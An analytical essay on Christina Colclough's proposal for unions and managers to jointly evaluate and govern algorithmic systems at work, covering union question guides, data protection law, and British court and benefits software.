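# Christina Colclough's co-governance model for algorithmic systems at work

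## The model and the argument for it

Under Christina Colclough's proposed co-governance model, managers and workers' representatives would jointly oversee the software that employers use to manage people. They would assess each system before it goes into use, check its results periodically for as long as it runs, and change it when the results are bad. Colclough, who founded the consultancy the Why Not Lab, published the proposal in 2020 as *Workers’ rights* in the online magazine Social Europe. She has a background in labour market research and led policy on the future of work in the global trade union movement, according to *Christina Colclough*, a profile by the European think tank FEPS.

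Employers now use such software widely. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an October 2026 survey of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in the EU. Of these, 42 per cent already used algorithmic management or other artificial intelligence (AI), and 36 per cent said they used it to monitor performance.

Colclough's term "algorithmic system" is deliberately broad. In *Digitalisation*, her guide for Public Services International (PSI), the global federation of public service unions, it covers any system that generates or uses data, with or without AI, and whose analysis leads to a judgement about a worker's performance or activities. Examples include a spreadsheet that ranks call handlers by speed and a machine-learning tool that scores job applicants.

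Shop stewards, whom union members choose to represent them to management, take part on the workers' behalf. They might gain this role by law or through a collective agreement, a contract between a union and an employer that sets terms for a group of workers. In Europe, the parties would also have a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) to start from. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, requires one before an organisation processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk.

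### Before use, after use, and the log

The cycle begins with an ex-ante evaluation, before the system goes live. Managers and stewards ask what the system is for and what data its makers trained it on. They look for risks of bias or discrimination against individual workers or groups of workers, and against citizens where the system affects a public service. They also ask whether the algorithm is fair and, if so, to whom.

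Once the system has run for a while, the two sides meet again for an ex-post evaluation, and periodically after that. They compare the results with the system's purpose, look for biases that nobody foresaw, check that the system complies with the law, and work out how to reduce any harm and modify the system. In the Social Europe article, Colclough also asks what the negotiated trade-offs are, which brings the exercise closer to bargaining than to auditing. Where a system cannot satisfy both sides on every point, she wants them to settle the difference openly.

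Both sets of findings go into a log. Colclough wants the log so that the parties can learn across systems, check legal compliance and hold management responsible for what it deploys. Recording the predictions matters as much as recording the outcomes, because without recorded predictions a manager can redescribe the system's purpose to fit the result. In a talk for the Carnegie Council, *L'IA comme outil d'autonomisation des travailleurs, avec Christina J. Colclough* (2020), she sketched a longer version of the log, which she was still refining. The developer would start it by recording the training data and the instructions to the algorithm, then hand it over with the tool. A German firm buying an American hiring system, for example, could then see what to adjust.

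Route planning for home-care workers is one of Colclough's examples of an algorithmic system. Suppose an employer wants to use it to cut travel time. The stewards might ask whether last year's visit records, which the system uses to estimate the length of visits, reflect how long a frail or confused client needs. Three months later, travel time has fallen, but the carers with the frailest clients run late every day and their punctuality scores have dropped. According to the log, neither side predicted this. The parties might then agree to give up some of the saved travel time to allow longer visits for some clients.

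### Data rights and the People Plan

Stewards need to see a system's data to examine it, so Colclough combines co-governance with a demand for rights over data. She follows workers' data through the four stages of the "data lifecycle at work". She took this idea partly from a 1997 code of practice by the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency.

At the collection stage, unions would negotiate over which tools gather data and from what sources, whether management has told workers about them, and whether workers may reject them. The analysis stage concerns inferences, which are profiles, scores or predictions about a person that the system derives from data. Employers can use inferences to set schedules and pay, or to decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss. Colclough sees a gap in the law here and wants workers to have the right to see, correct, block or delete inferences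 about them. On storage, she feared in 2020 that talks in and around the World Trade Organization would let companies move workers' data to wherever privacy protection was weakest. The last stage, which she calls off-boarding, covers deleting data and selling or transferring it to third parties. Unions would have the right to know who receives the data and to object, and could demand deletion once the data had served their original purpose.

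Some of these rights already exist in European law, but in most other places they would be new. The GDPR gives people access to their personal data, including inferences that identify them, and Colclough notes that a union can coordinate access requests across a company. The analysis stage is most relevant to the co-governance model, because stewards who cannot compare scores between groups of workers are unlikely to find bias in them.

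The People Plan addresses harm that changing the software cannot fix. A scheduling system may do what both parties intended and still leave some staff without a job. Colclough would require employers who adopt disruptive technology to retrain their current workforce and to support the people they displace with training and help towards a new career. She argues that an employer who buys a scheduling tool has already paid for market research, consultants, the product and perhaps training for managers, and should budget for the effect on staff as part of the same investment. She told the Carnegie Council audience that when employers call for reskilling in general terms, she answers, "Are you going to pay?" An Uber driver, for example, cannot take two or three weeks off without income to go on a course.

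### Why the employer should not judge alone

Colclough argues for the model mainly on grounds of fairness. She wrote in Social Europe that "no employer can assess fairness unilaterally", because what is fair for the employer is not necessarily fair for the workers. In the home-care case, a manager might honestly think it fair to give every carer the same number of visits, while the carers think the frailty of the clients should count, and they could not determine who is right by collecting more data.

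That is a good argument for consulting workers, but it does not quite justify joint control, since an employer could survey the staff, or hire an auditor to interview them, and still make the decision alone. Joint control requires the further premise that when two parties' interests conflict, neither should decide alone. Unions already apply this premise to pay and hours, and Colclough accordingly treats the collective agreement as a mechanism of accountability, but anyone who doubts the premise about pay will also doubt it about software.

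It is also difficult to decide who should speak for the people affected. Shop stewards answer to the members who elected them, but a hiring tool affects applicants, who have elected nobody at the firm, and a benefits system affects claimants. In *Keeping Work Human with Dr. Christina Colclough*, an interview for the podcast Pondering AI, Colclough extended the model to include other groups, so that associations of disabled people or young families, for instance, would help assess a system that decides their benefits. Job applicants are still harder to include because they rarely have an association.

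Her other reasons are more practical. She argues that managers often do not understand the systems they have bought. Executives tell the IT department to buy a system, the human resources department uses it, and nobody is clearly responsible for monitoring what it does. She calls this "managerial fuzz". One chief executive told her that the firm's managers had no time to learn to govern their tools because the firm introduced a new one every four months on average. Before the 2020 lockdowns, she also asked employers at her talks whether they had governance mechanisms and knew how to unpack an algorithm, and she says they all answered no.

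These anecdotes are believable, though there is no count of who answered. But it is not obvious that stewards know more than managers, and Colclough writes that many stewards are unaware of the systems in their companies. Joint oversight will help if the stewards' questions make managers find out about the systems, and if somebody trains both sides. It will also take time, since a firm that adds one system every four months will have nine to re-evaluate after three years, besides assessing each new one. Colclough responds that getting this right does take time, and that companies are wrong to treat the time as a burden.

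Colclough relays an estimate that third-party vendors supply 90 to 96 per cent of the AI systems in companies, though she grants that a firm figure is hard to give. An employer may have neither the right nor the means to alter such a system. This strengthens the case for monitoring, but it also weakens the model's last step, because the parties may find a bias and be unable to remove it.

She proposes two ways around the problem. In *Digitisation in the public sector*, a 2023 report for the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the British union federation, she recommends that public bodies' supplier contracts include joint access to the data and a right to demand amendments when a system does harm. She also proposes bargaining over how a system is deployed when workers had no part in its design. For example, an employer might track miners, drivers or home-care workers for their safety, but agree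 to collect no data after working hours and never to use the location data to evaluate them. Such limits require little from the vendor and may be the easiest part of the scheme to use.

### Systems that change after approval

A single check at purchase can miss faults that appear later. In the Pondering AI interview, Colclough asks how anyone can certify something that is changeable by nature, and gives the example of ChatGPT, which may answer the same question differently tomorrow. In the TUC report, she writes that many digital technologies, especially those built on machine learning, are "self-learning systems".

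That description is too broad. Some systems keep learning in use, adjusting themselves as new data come in, so their behaviour can change without anyone deciding that it should. But with many machine-learning products, the developer trains the model before release and it stays the same until the next update. A chatbot can give varying answers without learning anything, since such programs usually choose their words partly at random.

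A fixed model can still go wrong when its surroundings change. A route planner fitted to last year's clients will make worse estimates once the service takes on frailer ones, and a manager may start to use its scores for a purpose that nobody assessed. So Colclough's conclusion still holds, for broader reasons than she gives, and the parties can use the distinction to decide when to check a system. A system that keeps learning needs frequent checks. The parties need notice of each new version if the vendor updates the system. New clients, new staff or a new use call for a fresh evaluation even if the software has not changed.

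Her example fits the argument less well. She writes in the TUC report that Amazon had to stop its automated hiring system because "it only hired men". The original Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), does not support this. It describes an experimental tool that gave applicants one to five stars, and does not say that the tool hired anyone. Amazon's team had trained the models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and the models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two all-women's colleges. The company noticed the problem by 2015. Engineers neutralised those terms but could not be sure that the models would not discriminate in other ways, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the rankings but never relied solely on them,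 while Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

The bias also came from the training data, so the case supports asking about those data before use. It provides little evidence about systems that deteriorate after approval, but the uncertainty over whether the repair worked is a reason to test again after every modification. Amazon found the fault without union involvement, but few employers have Amazon's engineers, and a firm that buys a finished product cannot inspect it as easily.

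### What data protection law requires

Colclough presents co-governance partly as an extension of duties that employers already have. She wrote in 2020 that the GDPR requires companies to carry out data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) on high-risk technology and that they are "also obliged to consult the workers", but that very few unions have access to these assessments or even know of them.

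Article 35, in the GDPR's *Chapter IV Controller and processor*, does require the organisation to describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights, and set out its measures against those risks. But the duty to consult is weaker than Colclough presented it. Article 35(9) reads: "Where appropriate, the controller shall seek the views of data subjects or their representatives", without prejudice to commercial or public interests or to the security of the processing. The British version, in *Section 3 Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*, keeps the same wording.

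The provision gives the employer discretion at nearly every point. The employer makes the first judgement about whether consultation is appropriate. It may ask workers directly rather than the union, it may withhold what it considers commercially sensitive, and the provision does not oblige it to follow the views it receives. Regulators have tended to support Colclough's position. In the TUC report she cites the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, which tells organisations to design a consultation process when a DPIA covers existing employees. She also cites the Article 29 Working Party, formerly the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, for the view that employers should consult a representative sample of employees. This guidance makes it harder for an employer to justify not consulting, but the law still requires consultation only "where appropriate". The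 2023 report describes consultation as something the regulators recommend, which is closer to the law than the 2020 article's account.

The law gives even less support to the half of the model that comes after use. Article 35(11) requires a review "where necessary", at least when the risk changes, and does not mention workers' views.

A DPIA is also limited in scope, since, as Aloisi and De Stefano point out, a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. They want the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act to make employers assess risks to equality, health and safety, autonomy and collective rights before they introduce a system and throughout its deployment. The responsible commissioner hoped the European Commission would adopt the Act in early December 2026. The requirement would put something like Colclough's two evaluations into law. Workers'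 part in the evaluations would still depend on bargaining, and Aloisi and De Stefano warn that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system only shortly before it is installed.

### When a union should refuse

A union that helps govern a system also helps management justify it. If the stewards have sat through the evaluations and agreed the trade-offs, management can answer a complaint about constant monitoring by pointing to their consent, and the union will find it awkward to campaign against something it approved. People have long had the same worry about participation outside the workplace. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute on data and AI, recalls the argument of Arnstein's paper "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" that participation is worth having where it shifts power, and that at its worst, as "tokenism" or "manipulation", it leaves people with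 less power than before.

Colclough's written account of the 2020 model partly supports this objection. The steps run from assessing to mitigating to modifying, and do not include withdrawing a system. Even the Governance Body, the standing joint committee she proposed in 2023, has the final say only over technical changes.

She replies that some systems should never be up for negotiation. The TUC report recommends that intrusive technologies that violate human rights "cannot be introduced into society". It also proposes a clause for collective agreements under which managers should not use a system if they cannot explain how it reaches its outcomes. In 2020 she already wanted unions to negotiate over workers' right to reject data-collection tools, so her scheme included the power to refuse from the start, though as part of the data rights and not the co-governance cycle.

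This deals with the clear cases but leaves open who decides whether a system violates human rights. The recommendation is a single sentence with no test, and an employer who wants a camera in every van will deny that the camera violates them. The stewards must then choose again whether to bargain over the camera or stay out. Aloisi and De Stefano go somewhat further, proposing statutory bans on intrusive surveillance and on monitoring union activity, and a duty on employers to suspend harmful systems.

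If a union stays out of co-governance, the company may well introduce the system anyway, without anyone from the workforce having examined it. In a guest blog for the Ethical Trading Initiative (ETI), Colclough argued that companies that leave shop stewards out of audits risk approving highly discriminatory systems. How this weighs against the union's independence probably varies by country. Colclough told Pondering AI that in her years as a researcher, workers in Britain, France and the United States spoke of management as "they", while those in Scandinavia, Germany and the Netherlands mostly said "we". A joint committee fits easily into a Danish firm where the two sides already talk. In a British or American firm, a union would do well to get its right to say no in writing before joining one.

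## The question guides and how to use them

A steward evaluating an algorithmic system with a manager needs to know what to ask. In Social Europe, Colclough phrased parts of the evaluation as questions. A fuller list followed in *Our Digital Future* (Colclough and Barria, 2021), PSI's training material for union organisers in Asia and the Pacific. The list starts from five questions in Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein's *Data Feminism*, such as who made a system and who might be harmed. Colclough and Barria thought these essential but insufficient, and added fourteen for unions to put to management. The additions are mostly about control, such as who owns the system, who is accountable for it, and what happens if management fails to govern it.

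The list is meant as a stopgap. Ideally, stewards would co-govern through joint bodies established by law or collective agreement. Until those bodies exist, asking questions is "an essential first step".

Colclough and Barria compared this approach with the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation. The answers produce a score, which determines the system's impact level. Colclough and Barria welcomed the assessment, but objected that nobody has to repeat it periodically and that workers have no part in it. Colclough's lists provide for both, but they produce no score, so stewards have to judge whether an answer is good enough.

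### The 2023 list

By 2023 the list had 19 questions under seven themes, and the TUC report prints it in full. *Training Material* (Colclough and Johnston, 2023), a handbook for PSI's bargaining officers, gives the reasons for the themes.

Transparency and procurement come first because many stewards do not know which algorithmic systems their employer uses. Stewards ask which systems affect workers and for what purpose, who designed and owns them, and how the contract divides control of the data between vendor and employer. Many stewards also cannot tell whether to turn to human resources or IT, a problem Colclough calls "managerial fuzz", so under the responsibility theme they ask which managers are accountable. They also ask what remedies exist if a system harms workers or management fails to govern it.

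The only question on the right of redress is how workers could challenge decisions that managers make with an algorithm's help. Under data protection and rights, stewards ask whether the employer sells workers' data or moves it outside the company, and how workers can see and correct their data. Colclough and Johnston would go further and let workers help decide what data the employer holds.

The harms and benefits theme covers the assessments management has made and how it monitors for bias, discrimination, work intensification and deskilling. Under adjustments, stewards ask how the parties can amend a system and how management will log the changes. How they can amend it depends heavily on the vendor's contract.

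The last theme, co-governance, covers how workers can take a permanent part in oversight and what skills both sides need. Colclough and Johnston point out that the responsible managers may work far from the people affected.

### What PSI changed in 2025

PSI developed its current version, the *Co-Governance Guide* (2025), with Colclough and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. It has 27 questions under eight themes. The new theme covers training, skills and competencies. Stewards ask which training policies will keep workers able to do their jobs as those jobs change, and whether management will help people whose work disappears to find a new career. These questions make much of the People Plan part of the discussion about software.

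Several additions require management to account for what it has already done. In 2023 stewards asked what assessments management or a third party had done, and a manager could answer by naming a document. They now ask whether management assessed the system's impact before introducing it, who was responsible, whether workers or their representatives took part, and whether they can read the result. They also ask how management keeps a system compliant when it changes or gains new functions.

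The biggest gain is in the questions under adjustments, where stewards ask whether management logs the changes it needs and the solutions developers propose, and whether workers can see the developers' replies, including any compromises between efficiency and fairness. This last question may be the most useful in either list, because a developer can build such a compromise into the code without a steward or local manager knowing. PSI added questions under co-governance about a whistleblower system and about sharing the gains from technology through training, shorter hours or higher wages.

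PSI also dropped some good questions, including a direct one about whether the employer sells workers' data. Stewards now ask whether the employer's handling of data, including "offboarding", complies with national data protection law, and how moving data to another jurisdiction affects workers' rights. An employer that sells data lawfully can truthfully say it complies without mentioning the sale. PSI removed the question about what happens if management fails to govern, too. The closest replacement is about what the supplier's contract provides if the system does harm, which shifts attention from the employer's failure to the vendor's.

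Less obviously, the 2025 questions drop the words "bias" and "work intensification". Stewards can still ask about equality, anti-discrimination law and unintended effects. But an employer can speed up work a good deal without breaking any law, and a steward who follows the list closely might not raise it.

Colclough has probably not changed her mind about the sale of data, since the Why Not Lab's Norwegian sister version, *Samstyring av KI på arbeidsplassen* ("Co-governing AI in the workplace"), keeps the question about it. That version also has 27 questions under eight themes. It adds one question about which data profiles the employer makes from employees' data and another about which profiles it compares employees with. Stewards who use PSI's list would do well to put back the questions on sales, bias and management's failure to govern.

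PSI instructs stewards to take the questions in order at first, skip any that do not seem relevant yet, and note which ones the law or their collective agreement already answers. Colclough and Johnston also advise them to write down the answers they expect before the meeting and compare these with the answers they get. The manager they usually meet may not know the answers, so stewards should be ready to meet technical experts, the people who negotiated the purchase and the heads of the departments that use the system.

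### The home-care scheduler

To show what stewards might find, Colclough and Johnston imagine a scheduling system for home-care workers. Its main purpose is to increase the number of clients per worker, and its secondary purpose is to improve client satisfaction. It uses data on past routes, clients' locations and satisfaction ratings, and its instructions are to match efficient routes with client "preferences".

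They foresee more stress for carers, because each will have more clients or less time for each. They also foresee bias against carers from less represented groups. Carers who do not match the preferences might get the worst hours. They might also get more of the sickest clients, on the assumption that the satisfaction of very ill people matters less.

Colclough and Johnston give no figures, so the ones below are illustrative. Suppose an employer has 40 carers who each work 420 minutes a day, making eight 40-minute visits and travelling for 100 minutes. Eight of the carers belong to an ethnic minority, and some clients have said they would prefer somebody else. Management expects the system to cut travel to 60 minutes, which would leave room for a ninth 40-minute visit.

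| Average per carer (illustrative) | Before | Ex-ante prediction | Ex-post result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients a day | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Travel a day, minutes | 100 | 60 | 87 |
| Length of a visit, minutes | 40 | 40 | 37 |
| Evening shifts a month, minority carers | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Evening shifts a month, other carers | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Very ill clients a day, minority carers | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Very ill clients a day, other carers | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

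Before the launch, the stewards should learn from the transparency questions who supplies the system and that its main purpose is to add clients, though management may have described the purpose to staff as better routing. They use the responsibility questions to find the manager who approved the instructions and ask what "preferences" means in practice. A client's preference for a carer who speaks her language is different in kind from a preference for a white carer. The stewards use the data protection questions to establish that the satisfaction ratings are also data about the carers.

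Under harms and benefits, management commits to the predictions in the table, and the stewards can record their own, perhaps that the minority carers will get more evenings. The training questions matter to the office staff who used to draw up the rota by hand. When the stewards ask about sharing the gains, they will find that management plans to use all 40 minutes of saved travel time for the ninth client.

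Three months later, travel has fallen by only 13 minutes, so the ninth visit has shortened the average visit by three minutes. The minority carers work more than twice as many evening shifts as their colleagues and see more of the very ill clients. An ex-post evaluation based only on averages for the whole workforce would miss this. One of these carers uses the right of redress to challenge her rota, and the log contains management's prediction of an even spread.

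The parties might then ask the vendor to ignore preferences except for language and personal care, and to cap evening shifts at six a month. If the vendor objects that satisfaction ratings will fall, the stewards will want to see that reply. The number of clients is harder to settle. Going back to eight would allow visits of almost 42 minutes even if travel stayed at 87 minutes, but it would defeat the employer's main purpose in buying the system.

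### From question to clause

Answers given in a meeting may not be binding, so Colclough and PSI encourage unions to rewrite the questions as clauses in collective agreements. The TUC report and the *Co-Governance Guide* both give the example of a question about who designed and owns the systems, and who the developers and vendors are. The resulting clause requires management to inform all workers, before introducing a digital technology, about the developers or vendors that have access to their personal data.

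The clause sets a time limit and helps workers who would never have thought to ask. But it is narrower than the question, because it does not cover a vendor that built the home-care scheduler and never sees the carers' data, or require management to reveal who owns the system. A union that wants every vendor's name would need to leave out the condition about personal data.

Such names can be hard to get. Colclough's interviewees for the TUC report told her that a freedom of information request about developers and vendors had been refused on grounds of commercial sensitivity. She argues that employers already have to disclose a good deal under Articles 13 and 14 of the UK GDPR, which give people the right to be informed about how their data is used. She also relies on a January 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that people can ask who has received their data. The ruling came after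 Brexit, so British courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it, and a British union is therefore safer with the clause.

Her other example in the TUC report concerns redress. The question is what mechanisms could ensure that workers can challenge decisions managers make with an algorithm's help. The clause gives workers the right to seek redress for any such decision "at all times", without "any negative repercussions". The protection against reprisals is a valuable addition, because a carer who contests this month's rota depends on the same manager for the next one.

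But the clause no longer includes the mechanisms, which were the difficult part. It leaves open who hears a complaint, how quickly, and what they can change. In the home-care case, the union might add that a steward and a manager from outside the scheduling team must decide each complaint within ten working days, and that the carer keeps her old rota until they do.

### The limits of asking

A manager can decline to answer a question unless a law or an agreement requires an answer. Colclough and Barria cite a Spanish decree that entitles works councils, which represent a company's staff, to information about the rules and instructions of algorithms that affect working conditions. Under that decree, a representative in Spain who asks what instructions the scheduler follows has a legal right to an answer.

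Even in the Nordic countries, where one would most expect the questions to work, legal backing does not guarantee that management and labour will discuss algorithmic systems. Three Norwegian unions worked with Colclough on their own guide and proposed a workshop on it for the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF). According to IGF's *Co-governing the digitalisation of work* (2025), a Nordic union summit that February made it evident that the two sides typically have no meaningful dialogue about these systems, although laws and agreements provide for it.

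Managers can also be wrong in good faith, as with the 60 minutes of travel. Comparing their answers with the stewards' expectations will expose some evasions, but not a mistake that both sides share. Workers' own records are a better check. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Colclough and Kate Lappin of PSI describe Las Vegas hotel housekeepers whose employer had them use an app that listed the rooms to clean. The housekeepers could show that the routing was bad without knowing how the app produced it. They recorded where it sent them and presented maps of the zigzag routes. Thousands of them won contract language that let them keep choosing the order of their work.

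Neither list includes a test for bias. A gap of nine evening shifts to four suggests discrimination but does not prove it, because some of the eight carers may have asked for evenings and eight is a small group. The parties would have to agree which groups to compare, how large a gap matters and who may see the data on ethnicity. *GWAIA* (2024), a guide that the Institute for the Future of Work wrote for the TUC, sets out a fuller process for union representatives, in which workers help to anticipate risks, choose measures to address them and monitor the system afterwards. Stewards might open the discussion with Colclough's questions and use a process like this for the evaluation.

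The guides have no rule for deadlock either. The last step in Colclough and Barria's 2021 drawing of the evaluation cycle is "Adjust, reject or reintroduce system", which adds an option to reject that was missing in 2020. But neither list has a question about who may reject a system. If management insists on nine clients a day and the stewards on eight, management will presumably get nine, unless the collective agreement sends the dispute to an arbitrator or keeps the old schedule in force until the two sides agree.

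In the TUC report, Colclough describes the guide as "aimed at capacity building" and as part of a gradual process of holding management accountable, not as a complete form of co-governance, so these objections are not decisive. The answers are meant to give unions the information they need to negotiate good clauses. On that view, even "I don't know" is a useful answer, and PSI tells stewards to expect it and agree a deadline for a proper answer. To prepare one, someone in management may have to read the vendor's contract for the first time.

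The questions seem well suited to that purpose, and they are easy to try. But an employer could keep answering them for years without conceding anything. Stewards can guard against this by agreeing at the first meeting on when negotiations over the clauses will begin.

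## Interviews with British public service unions

In late 2022, Colclough interviewed trade unions and workplace representatives about the digital systems that British public services had introduced. She combined the interviews with desk research in her 2023 report for the TUC. She quotes the interviewees anonymously and does not say how many there were, how she chose them or which unions they belonged to, so readers cannot tell whether a complaint was common or came from a single office.

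The timing of the interviews may also have affected the answers. Members of PCS, the civil service union, had been striking since September 2022 over one of the systems she asked about. HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), which runs the courts, told the Law Gazette that about 200 of its 19,000 employees had voted to strike. But the strikers were legal advisers and court associates, who use the system in the courtroom, so the whole workforce is not a good basis for comparison. People in a dispute have a motive to describe their employer harshly, but they have probably also examined the software more closely than anyone else.

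Two systems came up most often in the interviews. The first is *Common Platform*, which HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS) built to manage cases in the Crown and magistrates' courts of England and Wales. Police, prosecutors, defence lawyers and court staff use it to share information about a case. The second is Universal Credit, which combines six older benefits for people who are out of work, ill or on low incomes. According to the National Audit Office, the state auditor, 6.3 million people were claiming it in December 2023.

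Neither system exists mainly to judge staff. Most of the complaints were about tools people must use to do their jobs, whereas Colclough's 2020 model was chiefly about tools employers use to manage people. She argues that the same principles suit both kinds of tool, which seems reasonable, but the interviews contain little about how unions deal with software that scores or schedules their members.

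### What the interviewees described

Staff often had to work around the software. One interviewee, who used to train case managers, said "we need to lie to the system" to get to the next stage of a case. The interviewee said these workarounds were among the hardest things to teach. Others described double filing, in which staff recorded the same work digitally and on paper to catch the system's faults. New recruits who did not know where the system failed made mistakes, became distressed and in many cases left. Their colleagues then had to train replacements, mostly with online videos.

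In the courts, legal advisers had taken over data entry from administrative assistants. One called the system "an unmitigated disaster" and said it altered what staff had entered and wrongly flagged people as suicidal. The extra work left less time for advising magistrates and helping defendants without a lawyer.

The interviewees thought consultation was mostly for show. One said managers passed concerns up but the executive did not take them seriously. Several felt that their own managers also had little say over the systems. Another interviewee said an equality impact assessment was "not worth the paper it is written on". It looked at who might face redeployment but did not break the figures down by gender, disability or caring responsibilities, although the interviewee believed that carers and disabled people were the worst affected.

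Only one of the quoted interviewees discussed performance management at length. At the workplace this person described, staff had to meet volume targets and management watched their breaks. The union had ended a pay scheme that capped how many people could receive the top rate, however well they worked. It apparently did this without a joint committee.

The interviewees were not hostile to everything. They agreed that the Common Platform's aim was sensible on paper and that both systems had improved.

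Independent evidence supports much of what the interviewees said about the courts. The National Audit Office's *Progress on the courts and tribunals reform programme* (2023) found that HMCTS had planned four temporary processes to bridge the gaps between the Common Platform and older systems. By the end of October 2022, it had registered more than 200, along with 250 workarounds. Users told the auditors that the problems far outweighed the benefits. The Public Accounts Committee's report of the same title blamed HMCTS's "failure to engage sufficiently with staff and stakeholders" for adding to the burden on courts. The government accepted the committee's recommendation to improve this.

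The complaints about Universal Credit are harder to attribute to software. One interviewee thought the government had made the application forms difficult on purpose, which would be a fault of policy. Staff shortages also matter, and better software would not fill the vacant posts. The National Audit Office's *Work coach shortage leads DWP to reduce support for Universal Credit claimants* covers a later period, but in the first half of 2024-25 the benefits department had on average 2,100 fewer work coaches than it estimated it needed.

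### An Advisory Board, then a Governance Body

Colclough proposes that every digital project in the public services have two joint bodies, one after the other. The first, the Advisory Board, would oversee development. Trade unions, central and local management, developers, vendors and the public would sit on it "in equal proportions". They would advise on the features and limits a system needs and deal with problems identified through human rights impact assessments.

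The developer or vendor would carry out one such assessment and the public service another. Both would consult the people affected and publish the results. Colclough takes the idea from a Dutch assessment in which a public body explains why it wants an algorithm, what data the algorithm will use and how staff will apply it, before deciding whether to go ahead.

Equal proportions would leave the unions with a minority of the seats, a fifth if management counts as one group and a sixth if central and local management count separately. HMCTS developed the Common Platform itself, so it could have filled the developers' seats as well as management's. The division of seats matters less on a board that only advises.

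At launch, the Governance Body would replace the Advisory Board. Its members would represent the workers or citizens subject to the system, local and central management, and the staff who use the system every day. Given what the interviewees said about their local managers, including central management makes sense, because local managers could hardly agree to change a national system. The public authority would have to make sure that the management and worker representatives had the skills for the job.

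The Governance Body would log its decisions, oversee repeated impact assessments and plan the follow-up. Any technical change the assessments showed to be necessary would need its final approval. It would also handle complaints from staff and the public and set up a whistleblower system.

Colclough does not say how the Governance Body would divide its seats or vote, so it is unclear who could block a change. She also does not provide for emergencies. When HMCTS discovered in September 2022 that the Common Platform's notifications were not reaching other agencies, it quickly added capacity to the email system that carried them. A sensible rule would let management make urgent repairs like this one without waiting for a committee to meet, then bring them to the next meeting for approval.

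The handover at launch is also awkward if the system is unfinished, and Colclough herself criticises these projects for putting unfinished systems into use. The first court began using the Common Platform in September 2020, and HMCTS was still developing it more than three years later. Either the two bodies would have to overlap, or the Governance Body would have to take on development as well.

### Digital representatives

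Colclough reports that some unions are considering a new workplace role, the digital representative, modelled on health and safety representatives. She thinks digital representatives should have legal rights to represent workers in discussions with the employer and the authorities, to investigate complaints, and to inspect the workplace and relevant documents. The employer would pay them for the time they spend on this and allow them to train.

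Her basic course for representatives covers what data and algorithms are and which laws apply. A more advanced course teaches them to map the systems in a workplace, find the managers responsible for them and read an impact assessment critically. Union officers would support the representatives with legal and policy expertise.

Digital representatives may be the easiest of Colclough's proposals for a British employer to accept, because none of the rights she lists would let a representative stop the employer from doing anything. A representative who inspected the log of workarounds in a magistrates' court could take it to management or the authorities, but management would still decide what to do about it. The proposal does not depend on the Governance Body, so a union could campaign for it separately.

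### Being consulted and having to approve

An employer who consults workers still makes the decision, but when a joint body has final approval, the employer cannot act until that body agrees. The two arrangements are easy to confuse because both involve meetings, minutes and requests for feedback.

HMCTS mostly offered its staff consultation. In its reply to the Public Accounts Committee, the government listed a new feedback form with service standards, a senior manager for each region, monthly webinars, regular meetings with trade unions and more staff involvement in setting priorities. In the Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), HMCTS's chief executive, Nick Goodwin, said that the share of legal advisers who were confident that HMCTS was addressing their concerns had risen from about 22 per cent in November to 58 per cent. Strikes were going on for much of that time, so the rise may not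 be due entirely to these measures.

Goodwin also said that he wanted legal advisers to come to HMCTS with their problems "rather than going to the unions or anyone else". A chief executive might understandably want that, but it falls short of co-governance. The ministry's most senior official, Antonia Romeo, spoke of staff "co-creating" the system, but Markson (2023) also quotes her in *HMCTS boss* as saying that "the fact of the programme isn't really a choice".

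Consultation can be frustrating for those consulted. In PCS's *Justice destroyed is justice denied*, a striking legal adviser describes giving written and oral feedback on the Common Platform since the first day, as well as an interview to the employer, without being able to make HMCTS listen. Consultation can also influence decisions. In 2024, HMCTS dropped its plan to replace the Digital Case System, which judges and lawyers use for Crown Court documents. *HMCTS cancels part of controversial Common Platform rollout* (Markson, 2024) reports that staff, judges and lawyers had said the old system worked well. HMCTS was also worried about the backlog of cases, and it made the decision itself. In HMCTS's *Criminal courts* (2026), the official in charge of the criminal courts service writes that the agency must listen to feedback, "not just" gather it, and be prepared to change course.

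The court staff gained some power to make decisions, rather than just comment on them, by striking. Legal advisers had objected to recording the outcome of each case live in the courtroom while also managing the hearing. *Court officials vote to end Common Platform dispute with HMCTS* (Markson, 2023) reports that the settlement let legal advisers and court associates choose which cases to record outside the courtroom, and that 66 per cent of those who voted accepted it. PCS remained free to campaign for scrapping the whole system.

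A Governance Body might not have secured the move of data entry out of the courtroom, because its final approval would cover technical changes, and the move changes how staff work without altering the software. Colclough's proposal would give unions a say over the software but leave some of the decisions that matter most to their members to ordinary bargaining.

### Who answers for the harm

Colclough does not want approval power to reduce the employer's liability along with its authority. She proposes a separate clause for collective agreements that always makes management the responsible party, liable for "intended as well as unintended harms" from the technology it deploys.

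Suppose a Governance Body must approve an update that makes notifications more reliable but adds five minutes of work to every case. The staff representatives, whose members already work late, persuade it to refuse. A notification then goes missing, and someone who should have been electronically tagged is not. Under Colclough's clause, management is liable even though it wanted the update and could not make it without the body's approval.

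There is a case for leaving liability with the employer, which chose the system, receives most of the savings and, unlike a court clerk who sits on a committee, can pay compensation. If liability were shared, few people would volunteer for the committee. The clause would also stop management from using the union's consent as a defence.

Even so, few employers will agree to be liable for decisions they cannot control. Public bodies have the further difficulty that their officials answer to Parliament for what they spend. When HMCTS abandoned its plan for a single system shared with the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), it wrote off £22.5 million, and Romeo had to explain the loss to MPs. She could not easily have explained it if a committee outside her control had made the decision.

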